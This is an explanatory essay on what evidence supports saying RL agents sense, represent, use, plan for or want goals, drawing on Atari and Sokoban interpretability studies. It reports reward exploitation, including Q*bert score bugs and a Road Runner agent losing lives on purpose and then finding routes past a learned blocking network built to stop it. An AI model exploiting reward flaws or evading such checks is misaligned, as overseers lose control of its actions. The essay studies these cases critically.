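Consider two simple rules for moving the paddle in Pong. The ball rule moves the paddle towards the height of the ball, and stays put if the two are within 4 pixels of each other. The opponent rule does the same with the opponent's paddle in place of the ball. The heights in this table are invented, and they count pixels from the top of the screen:

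| Situation | Ball | Opponent | Agent's paddle | Ball rule | Opponent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal play | 60 | 62 | 90 | up | up |
| Normal play | 120 | 117 | 100 | down | down |
| Normal play | 85 | 87 | 84 | stay | stay |
| Opponent stands still | 120 | 50 | 100 | down | up |
| Opponent stands still | 55 | 50 | 90 | up | up |

In normal play the two rules nearly always agree, because the opponent's paddle follows the ball closely. Hours of recordings would contain few situations where they differ, whereas a few rallies against a motionless opponent would contain many. A single changed screen may not be enough to distinguish them, though. In the last row, both rules move the agent up because the ball and the opponent are both above it.

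Some pairs of rules produce the same play however the game is changed. For example, one agent might choose its move by comparing the heights of the ball and the paddle, while another looks up the move in a huge table that lists every combination of heights. If the table contains the same moves that the comparison would choose, the two agents play identically on every screen. A researcher has to look inside the network to find out which rule an agent uses.

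An enormous number of rules can fit a recording of an agent's play, even in a tiny world. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and coloured balloons. If the triangle chooses each move using only the type of cell ahead (six types) and its last move (four directions), there are 24 situations it can face. With four possible moves in each, there are 4²⁴ possible rules, or about 280 trillion. If a recording covers ten of the 24 situations, 4¹⁴ of those rules (about 268 million) fit every move in it. Most of them would be absurd, and training probably favours some rules over others, but we usually don't know which.

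### Five claims of increasing strength

A phrase like "it goes for the tunnel" can stand for several claims, and they need different evidence. From weakest to strongest, someone might mean:

| Claim about the agent | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| It is sensitive to X | Changing X changes the network's output | Change X alone and compare the outputs |
| It represents X | Its activations carry information about X wherever X appears | A probe that works on new layouts and does better than probes of the raw screen and of an untrained network |
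| It uses X | That information affects its moves | Edit the information and see the predicted change in its moves, which random edits don't cause |
| It plans for X | It chooses moves by forming and evaluating sequences of future actions that lead to X | Find such sequences before the agent acts, see it revise bad ones, and change its behaviour by altering them |
| It wants X | It works towards X in varied circumstances | Block the usual route, or separate X from the cues and points that normally come with it, and see whether the agent still heads for X |

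An agent that meets one standard may not meet the next. The probing experiments showed that even an untrained network can encode the ball's position, and that a trained network can encode information that never affects its moves.

Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a 2015 post about DQN, lists tunnelling in Breakout among the agent's "surprisingly far-sighted strategies". Readers will probably conclude that the agent aims for a tunnel, which could mean the third, fourth or fifth claim.

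When Atrey and colleagues moved the wall, the saliency of the gap changed, so their agent's output depended on the gap. The evidence that networks represent tunnels is more limited. Zahavy and colleagues found groups of activations for situations with a tunnel on the left, but the highlight in Atrey and colleagues' saliency maps didn't follow the tunnel to the other side. This is evidence that networks register a particular gap in a particular place, not that they have a general concept of tunnels.

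Nobody appears to have edited a Breakout agent's information about the tunnel to see where it then sends the ball, so the claim that the agent uses this information is untested. The PPO agent that Tosch and colleagues studied did not seem to aim for tunnels.

DQN's value estimate rose before the ball broke through the wall, and this was the main evidence for planning. But training produces such a rise even if the network only recognises the current situation and doesn't look ahead during play. Each update pulls the value of a situation towards that of the next one, so over many games the high value of having the ball behind the wall spreads back to the situations that usually come before it. If the value after the breakthrough is 23, a situation ten decisions earlier should have a value of about 23 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 20.8, even if no bricks fall in between.

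Agents that never estimate values can also dig tunnels. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train networks much like DQN's. In each round, their program made 798 copies of a network, added random noise to each copy's weights and had each play a game. It then combined the 50 best copies into the next network, with higher scorers counting more. Their best Breakout network made a hole on one side of the wall and sent the ball through it, but the same network quickly lost when the game started slightly differently. Over 30 games, it averaged 106 points with a standard deviation of 158.

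None of this evidence supports the claim that a Breakout agent aims to dig a tunnel through the bricks. An agent with that aim should dig elsewhere when its usual column is unavailable, and it should do so from more than a few starting positions.

### Play that looks deliberate

Chrabaszcz and colleagues also found two strategies in Q\*bert that are hard to describe without talking about intentions. In one, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is right beside it, then jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra life, so the agent keeps repeating this.

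In Q\*bert, an agent finishes the first level and then hops around seemingly at random. Because of a bug, the platforms start to blink and the score climbs to nearly a million, but the game doesn't move on to the next level. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that the previous record was around 24,000 and that even the developers of a different version of the game hadn't known about the bug.

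With the same weights throughout, this agent got a low score in 22 of 30 test games. An agent that knew about the bug would presumably head for it every time, so this one probably isn't exploiting it deliberately. The evolution strategy only needed a network whose hops sometimes triggered the bug, because one enormous score was enough for selection to favour it.

The other Q\*bert results are another reason for caution. The test games differed only in the number of idle steps at the start, which was at most 30. In nine of the 12 sets of results that Chrabaszcz and colleagues report for this game, the network got the same score in all 30 games. It may well have played the same game 30 times, and a memorised list of hops would then have done equally well. One could test whether the baiting agent responds to its enemy by holding the enemy back for a second and seeing whether the agent waits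 for it.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that learns to "intentionally kill itself" in Road Runner, a game in which a coyote chases the player. The agent loses a life at a precise moment on the first level and then has to repeat part of that level. It scores more there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. The paper credits this finding to earlier work by Bellemare and others.

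To stop the agent from losing lives, a person watched it play for four and a half hours and blocked moves that would have lost one. A second network learned to imitate the person and took over the blocking. This worked at first, but after 16 million frames the agent had found a new way to lose a life. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote, in a position that the blocking network presumably didn't classify as dangerous.

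After losing one route to its goal, the agent found another during training, by what Saunders and colleagues call a random search. Some of its varied moves happened to get past the blocking network, and training strengthened them because they led to more points. This looks like determination in the agent, but the training process kept finding the ways to die. Showing that the agent itself does this would require freezing its weights, blocking its usual way of dying and seeing whether it finds another within a few games.

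Saying the agent dies "intentionally" is partly right, because the deaths are not accidents. Training would not have produced them if they hadn't increased the agent's reward. This explains why the agent has the habit, but it doesn't show whether anything in the network predicts that dying will replay the level.

### The case for describing agents by their goals

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) gives a reason to talk about goals anyway. He considers a chess player trying to predict a computer's next move. The player could take the physical stance and trace what happens in the circuits, or take the design stance and follow the program, assuming that every part works as intended. Neither approach is workable against a good chess computer. The player can still take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer has certain goals and information and will choose the most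 rational move.

Dennett holds that such a prediction does not depend on whether the computer "really" has beliefs and desires. Choosing a stance is a practical decision, and a person can switch between stances.

People who watch Atari agents are in much the same position as the chess player. Nobody can predict a DQN's next move by working through its weights by hand, but they can predict most of its moves in normal Pong by assuming it wants to return the ball.

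A description in terms of goals can be the best one even for a system that does no planning. Orseau and colleagues use the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Without search, this network only reacts to the position on the board, yet it plays at a high level. "It wants to win" is a much shorter description of the network than the long list of weights needed to describe its mechanism. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

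They turn this comparison into a calculation. Let *G* be the probability of the observed moves averaged over a set of possible goals, and *D* their probability averaged over a set of rules that map inputs directly to outputs. If both kinds of description start with equal odds, then

P(agent | moves) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

Suppose each of 20 moves has a probability of 0.9 under the goals and 0.8 under the direct rules. Then *G* is 0.122 and *D* is 0.012, so the probability that the system is an agent is about 91%. This figure depends on which goals and rules the observer included. Because it is calculated only from inputs and outputs, a planner and a giant lookup table that make the same moves both get 91%.

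*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that one system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and it questions whether behaviour can, even in principle, separate agents from non-agents. The Road Runner agent fits this view because the explanations "it wants points" and "it wants to stay on the first level" predict the same deaths.

The intentional stance therefore doesn't justify inferring a mechanism. It also works only while the system behaves sensibly for its supposed goal, and Dennett points out that hidden design weaknesses can make the stance's predictions fail without warning. In Alien, one of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' agents picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appear and collected points for eliminating them. Someone who took this for a tactic would expect the agent to leave when the item wore off,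 but the agent couldn't detect that it had worn off. Pong agents that lose to a motionless opponent are a similar case.

According to Dennett, a person playing against a computer takes the intentional stance toward it, a person redesigning it takes the design stance, and a person repairing it takes the physical stance. Researchers who want to know how an agent will behave in a changed game are in the redesigner's position, so they need to know how the agent works.

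### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban provides much better evidence of planning. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush, Chung and colleagues, studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. The agent's network has three recurrent convolutional layers, which run three times before each move, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board.

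Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They looked for evidence of each.

One test for plans used linear probes trained on the agent's 32 activations for each square. The first probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The second predicted from which side the agent would next step onto it. Both did far better than probes trained on the board itself. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often before the agent had moved.

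The routes also changed in ways that suggest the agent was evaluating them. In some levels, a longer route that worked replaced a direct but impossible one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded routes became more accurate. This extra time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the point in training when the probes began to work well.

For the last condition, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and a direction pointing down the long route at its start. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated the test with random directions of similar size:

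| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random edits worked about 30% of the time in most cases, so a 56% success rate is less impressive than it sounds. The results for the third layer are hard to explain unless the agent follows the decoded routes.

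Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another agent with this design. They didn't need probes, because individual channels (grids with one number per square) are active wherever the agent will push a box in a certain direction. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they erased what 59 such channels had stored from the previous step, and by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

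The weights between these channels extend a route square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Obstacles add negative values, which travel back along a route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the agent could solve a 40-by-40 level despite training only on 10-by-10 boards. This result supports the description much more strongly than a plausible match with the agent's play would.

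The work of Taufeeque and colleagues also shows why it is risky to infer an agent's motives from its play. Their agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, but the activity in the channels doesn't reflect how long a route is. Routes grow by a few squares at a time, so the shorter one usually connects to the target first and then suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to get the agent to take the longer route. An observer who knew only that the agent loses 0.1 points of reward for each step in training would naturally say that it takes the shorter route to avoid the penalty.

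The researchers conclude that the agent pursues a goal through internal planning and has learned its own value function, which differs slightly from its training reward. The evidence for planning is strong. Whether the agent wants the boxes on the targets depends more on how one defines wanting, but that question now concerns a known mechanism.

### What the same test would need on Atari

*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), which introduced this type of network, reports results for five Atari games chosen for their "planning flavor": Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Alien, Asteroids and Up'n Down. The network clearly beat networks with ordinary recurrent layers in Asteroids and Up'n Down, but did about as well as them in the other three. Its Breakout scores therefore give no particular reason to suspect planning.

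To test whether a Breakout agent plans a tunnel, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Train the agent on many different walls, so that it can't succeed by memorising responses to one. Rebuilt versions of the game make this possible.
2. Train a probe to predict which column of bricks the agent will hit after its next few returns. Once the ball has left the paddle, its path is a matter of physics, so the probe has to predict returns that the agent hasn't made yet. It should also do better than probes of the raw screen and of an untrained network.
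3. Pause the game, keep the network running and check whether the predictions improve. Then fill in a half-finished tunnel and see whether the predicted column changes.
4. Edit the activations to favour a different column. The agent should send the ball there more often than it does after random edits of the same size.

The original DQN is a poor candidate for planning, because it makes each decision in one pass through five layers and keeps nothing from earlier decisions. However, planning may not require recurrence. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning in a Sokoban network with 24 blocks of layers and no recurrent connections, where routes seemed to develop from one block to the next.

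The closest thing to an Atari test so far, in an appendix to the same paper, uses an agent that plays Mini PacMan, a simplified game with randomly generated mazes. Probes could recover little of the agent's route for the whole episode, but they could predict which squares it would visit in the next 16 steps. The predicted paths often led to a power pill or to a ghost that the agent could eat. Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary. They report no edits to this agent's activations, so the results support "represents" on the scale above, but not "uses".

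### Larger networks, other tasks and language models

The experimental methods should carry over to other tasks more easily than the findings. Atrey and colleagues expect their way of testing claims to work in other tasks where the network's input is an image. Researchers who can't edit the environment itself can sometimes edit the image instead, though this is more tedious.

There is little Atari evidence on larger networks. IMPALA, which has a more complex network than DQN, coped better with the changed games of Blüml and colleagues, but its training also differed, so the network may not be the reason. Larger agents may not all have the weaknesses of small ones.

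The Sokoban findings come from a favourable case, because the board is a grid, each move affects only neighbouring squares, and the network contains a matching grid. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The Sokoban paper also likens the way its agent revises routes to the way DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, sometimes stops and corrects itself in its written reasoning. But researchers found the Sokoban agent's revisions in its activations, and confirmed by editing those activations that the routes affect its moves. DeepSeek-R1's corrections are behaviour seen in its text, and the paper doesn't test whether a similar process produces them.

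Taufeeque and colleagues write that language models are more complex than their Sokoban agent, but that the algorithms researchers have explained inside language models are mostly simpler than the agent's. A possible exception is the work of Lindsey and others on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gives many small explanations that would add up to a larger one. Each explanation holds only for the prompt studied, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to every input. As of 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues considered it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise for a goal, though they appear to reason.
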